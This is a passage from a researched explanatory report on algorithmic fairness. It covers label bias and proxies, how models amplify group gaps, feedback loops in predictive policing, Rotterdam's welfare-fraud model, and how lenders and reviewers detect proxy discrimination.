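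| Data and groups compared | Gap with no fault added | Disadvantaged group removed | One in five favourable outcomes changed | All favourable outcomes changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income (Adult), by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
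| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending (Compas), by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment (Folktables), by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing 80 percent of the disadvantaged group never changed the average gap by more than 3 points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, while changing one in five favourable outcomes widened it significantly in four of them. In the income data, that change raised the gap for women from 8 to 21 points.

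Label bias did the most damage when proxies were strong. In the four comparisons with a proxy strength above 0.9, changing all the favourable outcomes produced gaps of 48 to 67 points. In the two with the weakest proxies, it made no significant difference. Ceccon and colleagues found that false outcomes tended to make the model worse at recognising favourable outcomes in both groups when proxies were weak, but mainly harmed the disadvantaged group when proxies were strong. Similarly, in the postcode example, the model can reproduce the old prejudice against group B only to the extent that postcode reveals who belongs to it.

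The datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also weakened the proxies within a single dataset. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, describes how they took the income data and removed the inputs most correlated with sex, one at a time. Cutting the inputs from 13 to 5 lowered the proxy strength from 0.93 to 0.56, and the same amount of label bias then widened the gap less. The problems of proxies and a faulty target therefore overlap, because the proxies determine how much of the target's error reaches the disadvantaged group.

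In six of the eight comparisons where label bias made one in five favourable outcomes false, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and only the one for marital status was clearly larger. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, reliable records from disadvantaged groups to test models rather than to train them.

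The experiments probably understate the importance of good sampling in some settings. A group can be missing from the training data without much harm if the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for every group, but this was not true of the credit scores in the earlier lending example. Ceccon and colleagues also treated the original outcomes as correct, although some, such as the reoffending records, may already contain label bias.

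### Judging a target without the true outcome

The main objection to this view is that checking for label bias requires knowing the true outcome, and builders use a stand-in because they don't know it. The rule for dropping an input has the same weakness, because a builder can calculate how the input correlates with the stand-in but usually has to assume how it correlates with the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption. They used the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county and trained two models to predict another arrest. Both models used age and number of past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. There was no record of who had offended again, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They gave each person a chance of offending that depended on age, past arrests and *ρ*,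 a number they chose to represent the effect of being in a heavily policed area.

Under their formula, a 30-year-old with one past arrest has a 31 percent chance of offending if the arrest was outside a heavily policed area. Inside one, the chance is 14 percent if *ρ* is −1 and 55 percent if *ρ* is 1. The model that left out the area predicted offending better when *ρ* was negative, and the model that included it did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. A builder can't work out the right value from the arrest records alone. Builders will keep the input if they think police go where the crime is, and drop it if they think police mostly create the difference in arrests.

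Mhasawade and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detecting label bias. Their method needs at least one other recorded outcome that is free of the bias, along with assumptions about what causes what. In the health data, they used the number of chronic illnesses as that outcome. But a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If this is more common among Black patients, the count understates their need, and the true gap was larger than Obermeyer and colleagues found. The blood tests and blood-pressure readings support the Obermeyer finding without relying on diagnoses, although these measurements also come from people who received some care.

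Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second outcome. They train a model on the recorded outcomes and check whether it separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well for the disadvantaged group, as it might if some of that group's outcomes were false. When they added label bias, the measure rose in most of the datasets but barely changed in the reoffending data. They accept that it may be impossible to tell faulty records from real differences between groups, so a builder must again choose between the assumptions Friedler and colleagues described.

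Builders can sometimes find better evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample. Even a sample too small to train a model could show whether an input helps. The phone data on speeding, for example, recorded how fast people drove whether or not the police stopped them. If the true outcome can't be measured, a builder can try a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

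## Whether learning enlarges group gaps or only copies them

People who say that a model amplifies bias may have different comparisons in mind. Some compare its outputs with the records it learned from. Others compare a flexible model with the simpler one it replaces. Still others track a model through repeated retraining on records that its own decisions helped produce. A model can widen the gap between groups on one comparison and narrow it on another, so each comparison needs its own evidence.

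### From scores to decisions

In the postcode example, the model scores postcode 1 at 0.87 and postcode 2 at 0.63. The average scores of groups A and B therefore differ by 19 points, down from the selectors' 30-point gap. But with a cutoff of 0.7, every qualified person in postcode 1 gets in and nobody in postcode 2 does. The gap then widens to 80 points, because 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in postcode 1.

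| How qualified applicants get in | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old selectors choose | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| A lottery uses each score as the chance of a place | 85% | 65% | 19 |
| Cutoff of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| The 300 highest scores, with ties broken at random | 95% | 55% | 40 |

All but the first row use the same trained model, so there is no single answer to whether "the model" amplifies the gap. Part of the change comes from the number of places. The selectors accepted 300 people, while a cutoff of 0.7 accepts only 200 and a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all 400. The last row is the best comparison with the selectors because it also accepts 300, and its gap is still 10 points wider than theirs. The selectors accepted 63 percent of the people in postcode 2, but a ranking places everyone in postcode 2 behind everyone in postcode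 1.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that grades the work of English language learners, traces amplification to the errors a model makes about each group. At the 0.7 cutoff, the model accepts 18 people from group A whom the selectors rejected and rejects 18 whom they accepted, so the group's acceptance rate does not change. In group B, it accepts 8 whom the selectors rejected and rejects 108 whom they accepted, so all 50 points of amplification come from group B.

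### Why models overpredict the commoner outcome

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues studied models that sort cases into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". They defined amplification as the share of cases a model puts in a class minus the share that belong there. They found two causes, and a builder can remove only one of them without making the model less accurate.

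Weak evidence is the cause that a builder can't remove. Suppose 150 of 200 borrowers repay, and a lender knows only who has a steady job. Of the 100 with steady jobs, 84 repay, compared with 66 of the 100 without. Everyone is more likely to repay than not, so the model with the fewest errors predicts that all 200 will repay and is wrong about 50. To match the true share of defaulters, it would have to predict that 50 people without steady jobs will default. On average, 33 of them would repay, and total errors would rise to 66.

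Leino and colleagues derive the size of this effect for inputs that are independent within each class and follow bell curves. Let *p* be the share of cases in the commoner class and *D* the distance between the two classes' averages, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate model then overpredicts the commoner class by

1 − *p* − (1 − *p*) Φ(*β* + *D*/2) − *p* Φ(*β* − *D*/2), where *β* = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *D*,

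and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If 75 percent of cases belong to the commoner class and the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, the model puts 79 percent of cases there. If they are only half a standard deviation apart, it puts 99 percent there. When both classes are equally common, the formula gives zero.

The avoidable cause, which can skew predictions even then, is gradient descent, a common training method that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. When records are scarce, the method tends to give weak inputs too much weight. If most of them point towards the same class, the excess weight adds up, and random variation in these inputs pushes too many cases into that class.

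To show this, Leino and colleagues made artificial data in which each class contained half the cases. Two strong inputs pointed towards opposite classes. The other inputs all pointed weakly towards class 1, averaging slightly higher in that class but varying a great deal. The researchers trained models on 100, 500 or 1,000 records and averaged the results over 100 runs. More weak inputs increased the skew towards class 1, and more records reduced it. In a similar test with 1,000 weak inputs, the model put about 74 percent of cases in class 1 instead of 50 percent. Some other training methods produced much less skew on the same kind of data, so the inputs alone did not cause it.

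Automated feature engineering can create these conditions because it adds hundreds of inputs without adding records. Feature selection may discard the weak inputs, but a search that keeps every feature that helps even slightly could retain many of them.

Leino and colleagues also tested a neural network that predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive", using a public collection called CelebA in which about half the photographs had the label. The network overpredicted the more common class by 7.7 percentage points. The researchers then kept only the inputs to its final layer that had the most influence in each direction, choosing how many to keep so that accuracy on the training data did not fall. This cut the overprediction to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6 to 79.9 percent, so most of the skew was avoidable in this case. The same method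 helped a great deal on some of the other datasets and not at all on one.

### When a skew between classes becomes a gap between groups

These results concern the classes a model predicts, not protected groups. The CelebA test does not show whether the excess predictions were mainly for men or for women. A model can overpredict one class while narrowing the gap between groups, or widen that gap while predicting each class at about the right rate.

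Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a model has little information about people except their group. If 90 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B repay, the most accurate model predicts that everyone will repay. The predicted repayment rate is 100 percent, above the true 75, but the predicted gap between the groups is zero, below the true 30 points. If instead 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B repay, the model predicts that everyone in group A will repay and everyone in group B will default. The predicted repayment rate is 50 percent, close to the true 55, but the predicted gap is 100 points, far above the true 30.

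A model that favours the more common outcome in each group widens the gap most when that outcome differs between groups A and B. This can happen even without the group column, because a strong proxy for group would have nearly the same effect.

Weaker evidence about one group can also create a gap where none existed. Suppose 75 percent of each group repays, and a lender approves anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Group A's credit records divide it into a half with a 95 percent chance and a half with a 55 percent chance. Group B's records are noisier, so they divide it into halves with chances of 79 and 71 percent. The lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B. With a cutoff of 70 percent, the noise would help group B, because the lender would approve all of it and still only half of group A.

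Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores are noisier for historically under-served groups, and they conclude that this difference is an important cause of unequal outcomes in the mortgage market. A lender could not correct the difference just by training a model more carefully on the same inputs.

### Later findings from image and language models

Much of the early evidence on amplification came from software that labels photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared how often each object appeared with a man in the training labels and in the model's predictions. The model increased the existing imbalance by 3.6 percentage points on average, and by 8.1 points for objects whose training imbalance was already above 70 percent. The imbalance grew for about two-thirds of the objects. In another set of pictures, the person cooking was a woman twice as often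 as a man, but five times as often in the model's predictions.

Later researchers found problems with the measure. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) points out that the formula counts an object only for the sex that appears with it in more than half of the training pictures, so an object that appears equally often with men and women adds nothing to the result, however skewed the predictions are. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) separated two errors that the original measure combined. A model may predict cooking because the picture shows a woman, or predict a woman because the picture shows cooking. A hiring model that never predicts an applicant's sex can make only the first kind of error. *DPA* (2024) found no existing measure that could show whether a model trained on balanced data had increased or reduced bias in a particular direction.

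With better measures, researchers found that amplification depends on how people build and run the model. In tests on small photographs, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification rose as the training set shrank, then fell when the set became very small. Amplification also did not change steadily with the model's capacity. The training-set result complicates Leino and colleagues' finding, for a simpler kind of model, that more records reduce the skew.

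Image generators show similar variation. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators on celebrity photographs, 58 percent of which showed women. The shallowest generator roughly matched the proportions in its training data, while deeper ones exaggerated them. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) kept a trained generator fixed and changed only the settings used to produce pictures. Some settings increased the bias and others reduced it, much as different cutoffs did in the postcode example.

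Theory has begun to explain some of these results. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when one group supplies nearly all the records, gradient descent can spend most of its training learning patterns that fit that group. In one experiment, the minority made up about 3 percent of the images. A network that had learned only from the majority needed an average of 469 more passes through the full data before it also fitted the minority. Builders often stop after a few hundred passes. Bachoc and colleagues say that a general theory of amplification is still largely missing.

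*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies typically find larger biases in language models' outputs than in their training data or in the people who wrote it. It also reports that many of these biases are growing with each generation of models. These findings make it hard to argue that models only copy their training data, but they don't show how much a particular lending or hiring model amplifies bias.

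### A flexible model and a simpler one

A bank replacing its credit formula may care more about how the new model's decisions differ from the old formula's than about the gap in its records. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied this change in the US mortgage market by comparing logistic regression (logit) with a random forest, which can find more complicated patterns in the same inputs.

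In slides on the study, Fuster and colleagues (2020) describe a dataset of 9.4 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The inputs included income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, but not race. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The researchers trained the models on 70 percent of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest predicted default slightly better, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.857 for the better of two logit versions.

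The two models often gave the same borrower different risk ratings. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that the random forest rated about 65 percent of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than logit did, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

One possible explanation is triangulation, in which the flexible model infers a borrower's race from the other inputs and uses it to predict default. But a flexible model can also treat groups differently without using race. Suppose 300 borrowers are split equally among three debt bands, and their chance of default depends only on the band.

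| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of default | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Prediction from a straight line | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Prediction from a flexible model | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Borrowers in group A | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Borrowers in group B | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The straight line gives both groups an average risk of 3 percent. The flexible model lowers group A's average to 2.6 percent and raises group B's to 3.4 percent, because more of group A is in the middle band, where the line overestimated the risk. Knowing a borrower's group would not improve these predictions. The 0.8-point gap is absent from the straight line's predictions, but it was already in the records, since 2.6 and 3.4 percent are the groups' true rates.

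To estimate how the change would affect borrowers, Fuster and colleagues simulated a market in which competing lenders charge each borrower just enough to cover expected losses and reject anyone whose loan would lose money at every possible rate. The table shows interest rates in percentage points above or below the average at the time.

| | Approved, logit | Approved, random forest | Interest rate, logit | Interest rate, random forest |
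|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The approval gap between White non-Hispanic and Black borrowers narrowed slightly, from 12.6 to 11.8 points. The gap in their interest rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 points, which would cost a borrower about $90 more a year on a $200,000 loan. Some of this widening could come from newly approved borrowers, who tend to be risky and pay high rates. But among people approved under both models, the rate gap separating Black and Hispanic borrowers from White and Asian borrowers also grew, from about 0.06 to 0.09 points. Rates also became more spread out within every group, most of all among Black borrowers.

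More people in every group got a loan, which supports part of the case for richer models. The results also show that approval rates alone can make these models look better than they are.

To separate triangulation from flexibility, the researchers added race to the logit formula, then let race change the weights of other inputs, then switched to a random forest that also used race. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from working out race, adding race to the logit formula should have produced most of the improvement. It produced only 3 to 9 percent, depending on the measure of accuracy. Letting race change the other weights added 2 to 22 percent, and the switch to the random forest accounted for the remaining 69 to 92 percent. When the researchers switched to the random forest first and added race afterwards, race contributed 6 to 10 percent.

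They conclude that flexibility caused most of the change. But their test divides up the improvement in accuracy, and an input that adds little accuracy can still noticeably move one group's average. The random forest was also somewhat better than logit at guessing which borrowers were Black or Hispanic, so the data allowed some triangulation. The models had only standard mortgage information, and a search through thousands of candidate inputs, such as shopping or location records, could reveal race much more clearly.

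### When decisions produce the next records

Fuster and colleagues compared the models at one point in time. In policing, a model's predictions can also affect its later training data, because officers find crime where its predictions send them.

PredPol, a company whose software several US police forces have used, forecasts crime with a formula first developed for earthquake aftershocks. The predicted rate in area *r* at time *t* is

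*λ*ᵣ(*t*) = *μ*ᵣ + Σ *θω* e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where *μ*ᵣ is the area's usual rate and the sum covers crimes recorded there at earlier times *tᵢ*. Each recorded crime raises the prediction, by an amount that depends on *θ* and *ω*, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula has no information about race.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied this method to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. According to The Markup (2021), the method would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The imbalance was already in the records, where some areas had 200 times as many drug arrests as others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say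 a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

Up to this point the software had only copied the imbalance. Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which patrols discovered more crime in the areas they visited and the software learned from those discoveries. Its predictions moved further from the true pattern of drug use, and it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. PredPol told Mic that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

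*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the result with a simple model. One officer patrols two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

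When crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the urn model does not reliably settle on an even split of patrols. If it starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. That share depends on early luck, because the neighbourhood with the first few recorded crimes gets more patrols and therefore more records.

If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose it currently gets a share *x*. Its expected share of new records is then

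11*x* / (11*x* + 10(1 − *x*)),

which is always more than *x* until *x* reaches 1. At 50 percent of patrols, B supplies 52.4 percent of new records, and at 90 percent it supplies 90.8 percent. A fair allocation would have stayed at 52.4 percent, B's share of the crime.

The process can be very slow. Suppose each neighbourhood starts with 50 records and the urn keeps every ball. Apart from chance variation, B's share of patrols reaches 60 percent only after about 7,100 more recorded crimes, and 90 percent after more than a trillion. Larger differences in crime and discarding old records both speed it up. Ensign and colleagues used figures for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime to simulate a version in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. The busier part should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share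 moved towards 100 percent.

Reports from residents limit the problem, because people can report crimes wherever the officer is. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60 percent, close to the correct 56.7 percent. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes only the records. The police leave a larger share of discovered crimes out of training for neighbourhoods that officers visit more often. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B and find crime on 10 percent of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then drop 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, which leaves 9 from each. In simulations of both the urn and PredPol, this brought the predictions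 close to the true crime rates, although PredPol's remained noisy. The correction would not help if officers recorded more of the crime they saw in one neighbourhood than in the other, because the remaining records would still contain that difference.

Feedback can take other forms. A lender gets no repayment records from applicants it rejects, so its mistakes about them can persist even if the number of misleading records doesn't grow. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes feedback through people who take a model's advice. In hiring experiments, participants who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If employers did the same, their choices could become training data for later models.

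### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

The best-known field test found no increase in racial bias. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day was assigned at random to either an algorithm or a police analyst, which chose 20 small target areas for the officers' maps. The officers did not know which had chosen them. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

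Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, though random assignment made it harder for their interests to shape the result.

The experiment is compatible with the Oakland simulation because it tested something different. Its algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that data on arrests or discretionary crimes might produce worse results. They also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have been biased too. Because the two methods alternated from day to day in the same divisions, any extra records from the algorithm's days could have influenced the analysts' later choices.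 A slowly growing feedback effect could therefore have appeared on the analysts' days as well as the algorithm's.

Using only victims' reports does not guarantee fair patrols either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-authors, in which residents of some districts reported a smaller share of the crimes they suffered. The software predicted too few hot spots in those districts, even though its data included no arrests. Residents there would have received less protection, a different harm from too many patrols.

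Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive software with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Feedback made both methods biased. The predictive software was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become more biased than hot-spot policing in a longer simulation. In some versions, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods. Feedback enlarges any imbalance produced by the records and the rule for sending patrols, and that imbalance may not harm the group with the longest history of mistreatment.

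### What would settle each comparison

A model's builder could check whether it widens the gap between groups by measuring that gap in the records, the scores and the final decisions, while keeping the number of people accepted the same. Retraining the model with more records and fewer weak inputs would show whether any extra gap was avoidable. These checks require knowing people's group membership, and they would not show whether the records themselves were fair.

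Mortgage data can't fully settle whether flexible models are worse for some groups than simpler ones, because the data include only loans that lenders made. A lender could score every applicant with both models and approve a small random sample of those who get conflicting predictions. Their repayments would show which model predicted more accurately for each group, and the interest rates they were offered would show who would pay more under the flexible model.

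Feedback takes longer to test. A police force would have to assign each district to one method for several years, so that records from one method did not influence the other. It would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers go, such as a regular survey of victims. The Los Angeles trial lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division. Semsar and colleagues simulated a longer period, 300 days, and still could not say which method would be more biased in the long run.

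## Whether reviewers can find proxies among hundreds of inputs

Measuring the gap between groups in a model's decisions doesn't show which inputs produce it. Ceccon and colleagues think policymakers may expect builders to find strong proxies and remove them. Finding them can be hard, partly because there are many inputs and partly because a proxy may look harmless to someone reviewing the inputs.

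### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some people only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

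The news organisation Lighthouse Reports (2023) investigated the model with the magazine WIRED. As Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the reporters spent nearly two years asking for records. The city gave them the model and its code but refused to release the training data, then accidentally included much of it in a file of charts. No other public agency they approached disclosed as much.

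The model had 315 inputs. About 20 concerned language, such as which language a person spoke and whether they had passed the city's Dutch requirement. Others recorded age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' opinions. A WIRED story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund gives the example of a caseworker who noted that a woman's clothes, make-up or hair were unsuitable for a job application. The model had no inputs for race, ethnicity or place of birth, so it could use ethnic origin only through proxies. Braun and colleagues considered language the strongest proxy.

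The reporters compared the model's scores for real groups in the training data, such as men and women. They also made two copies of the data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in scores had to come from the sex column. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

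When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model put about 2.2 times as many people in the high-risk group as when they set it to good. Setting everyone's gender to female put 1.25 times as many people in that group as setting it to male. Younger people also scored higher, and age was the model's most important input. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

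The two tests sometimes gave different results. In the real records, women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but when only sex changed, the difference was almost 0.02. Other inputs had offset about half the effect of sex. Parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the data, but changing parenthood alone explained only a small part of this. Most of it came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships.

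Braun and colleagues had no record of who had committed fraud, so they could not tell whether any group's higher scores matched a higher rate of fraud. They could also test only a small number of combinations, because the 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and more than 5 million sets of three. They therefore built profiles out of traits that raised scores on their own, and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. This approach would miss inputs that affect scores only in combination.

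However, reviewers could notice 20 inputs about language without checking 49,455 pairs. The Dutch Court of Audit, which examines public spending, gave fluency in Dutch as an example of an input that could lead to discrimination. The city's code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scorers, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. A second WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after criticism from outside auditors. Rotterdam later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city has not used the model since the beginning of 2022, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

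### Why a reviewer can miss a proxy

Anyone who read the list could spot the language inputs, but many proxies can't be spotted that way, partly because some inputs reveal a trait only in combination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls a single revealing input a simple proxy and a set of inputs that reveals a trait together a complex proxy. Its example is a school that used to admit only boys. Suppose 1,000 men graduated before the school began admitting girls, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women have graduated since. Two-thirds of its graduates are men, so having attended the school is only a moderate clue to a person's sex. Age alone is hardly a clue, but combined with attendance it can settle the question, because every graduate above a certain age is a man.

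A combination may also matter only for some people. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. A single applicant who wants a car loan must therefore be a man, while a married one could be either sex. A reviewer who looked at all applicants together could easily miss this.

Constructed inputs are harder to review because they may have no plain meaning. An analyst could combine school and graduation year into an input called "attended a single-sex school", and a reviewer would see the problem at once. Software that found the same combination might label it only with a formula. Location data can also be precise enough to show that someone entered a place of worship or a women's toilet, as Weerts and colleagues point out, but a reviewer who saw only the coordinates would not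 know that.

Even some of Rotterdam's original inputs had unclear meanings. One column used codes for 265 languages to record which one each person spoke. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it didn't know what this meant. The model put a disproportionate number of them in the high-risk group. Braun and colleagues also found that caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with weak Dutch. An empty comment field was therefore a slight clue to a person's language skills, though the field's name wouldn't have suggested this.

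Correlated inputs can also replace one another. Gillis and Spiess showed this with the lasso, a method that fits a formula while penalising large weights, so that many inputs get a weight of zero. They simulated a population of borrowers from real mortgage applications in Boston, drew ten random samples from it and fitted the lasso to each, with more than 80 candidate inputs. The lasso chose some inputs consistently, but its other choices varied between samples with little pattern. They compared the first three formulas by race, and each group's distribution of predicted risk was still similar across the three.

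The choices varied because many inputs contained overlapping information, and small chance differences between samples decided which ones the lasso kept. A reviewer who approved the inputs in one formula could therefore find different inputs in the next, even though both formulas affected each group in much the same way. This matters for any model that is retrained regularly. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only about 70 percent of the inputs were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions.

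Overlapping inputs also weaken the common check of removing one input and seeing what changes. In the earlier example with 25 weak inputs, the model preserved about 15.3 points of the selectors' 30-point gap. With any one input removed, the other 24 would still preserve 15.0. A reviewer who removed each input in turn would see a change of only about 0.3 points each time, so every input would seem hardly to matter.

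Reviewers can also miss proxies when they rely on averages across all applicants. Suppose half of 10,000 applicants belong to group B, and 50 applicants, all from group B, once belonged to the same club. Membership reveals the group of those 50 people with certainty, but its correlation with group is only 0.07 because the other 9,950 applicants were not members.

Weerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a well-known set of US census records covering 48,842 people. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. On their scale, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), a person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.27 as a proxy for sex. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 recorded as wives were women. The overall score was low because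 the column's other values, such as "own child", were much less informative about sex.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tested several such averages on simulated data. One input had a value that only 1 percent of people shared. Even when about 92 percent of those people belonged to a group that made up 20 percent of the population, the input's correlation with the group was only 0.19. That is slightly below the correlation of each weak input in the 25-input example.

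Finally, the builder may have no record of the protected trait. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* proves that its formal method can't identify any proxy for a trait that is missing from the available background knowledge. In Rotterdam, the city refused to tell the reporters how many of its welfare recipients had a migrant background, so they had to rely on language as a sign of ethnic origin.

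Outside mortgage lending, US lenders rarely ask borrowers for their race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. A lender that does this can't use the estimates to test how well a zip code reveals race, because the estimates already depend on where people live. Lenders often have no data on other traits, such as disability and national origin.

### What lenders check

US lenders have been checking models for discrimination for decades, though little of this work is public. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about this work. Reviewers usually start by reading the list of inputs, looking for protected traits and asking whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then measure how closely the remaining inputs correlate with protected traits.

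A former regulator described how lenders sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Builders may not use red inputs, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit. These lists are quick to apply and should catch many simple proxies. They are less useful against complex ones, because several green inputs can together reveal a trait. A list also can't include an input that software hasn't constructed yet.

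No regulator has said how much correlation with a protected trait is too much, and practice varies widely. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex, though the law covers other traits, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A lawyer at another institution said the institution often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data. When a model showed a gap between groups, most interviewees removed one input at a time and retrained the model. Another engineer called this an old method that no longer works.

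Many lenders also keep data on race and sex from the people who build the models, because they worry that using it could count as disparate treatment. A separate team does the testing. One engineer recalled that after a bad result, the builders would learn only that they had to change the model and would have to guess how. Another institution lets its builders run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs, since someone who ran it 150 times could start to work out the hidden demographic data.

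The interviews did not cover small lenders, and some interviewees may have made their employers' work sound better than it is. Even so, every interviewee at an institution covered by the lending laws described a team responsible for this work. Such teams are much less common in other industries.

### A test for revealing values

Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of an input instead of its average correlation. The reviewer divides the input's values into regions, such as ten income bands, and calculates what share of the people in each region belong to a protected group. The test flags the input if the share in any region is at least

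*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of everyone in the data and *B* is the strength of evidence that the reviewer requires. In terms of odds, the test flags a region if being in it multiplies a person's odds of belonging to the group by at least *B*.

If a reviewer sets *B* at 10, the odds for a group that makes up 3 percent of applicants rise from 3 to 97 to 30 to 97, so *T* is 0.24. For a group that makes up half of applicants, *T* is 0.91. Using the same threshold for every group would require much stronger evidence for small groups. A threshold of 0.95, for example, would require evidence of strength 19 for the larger group and about 614 for the smaller one.

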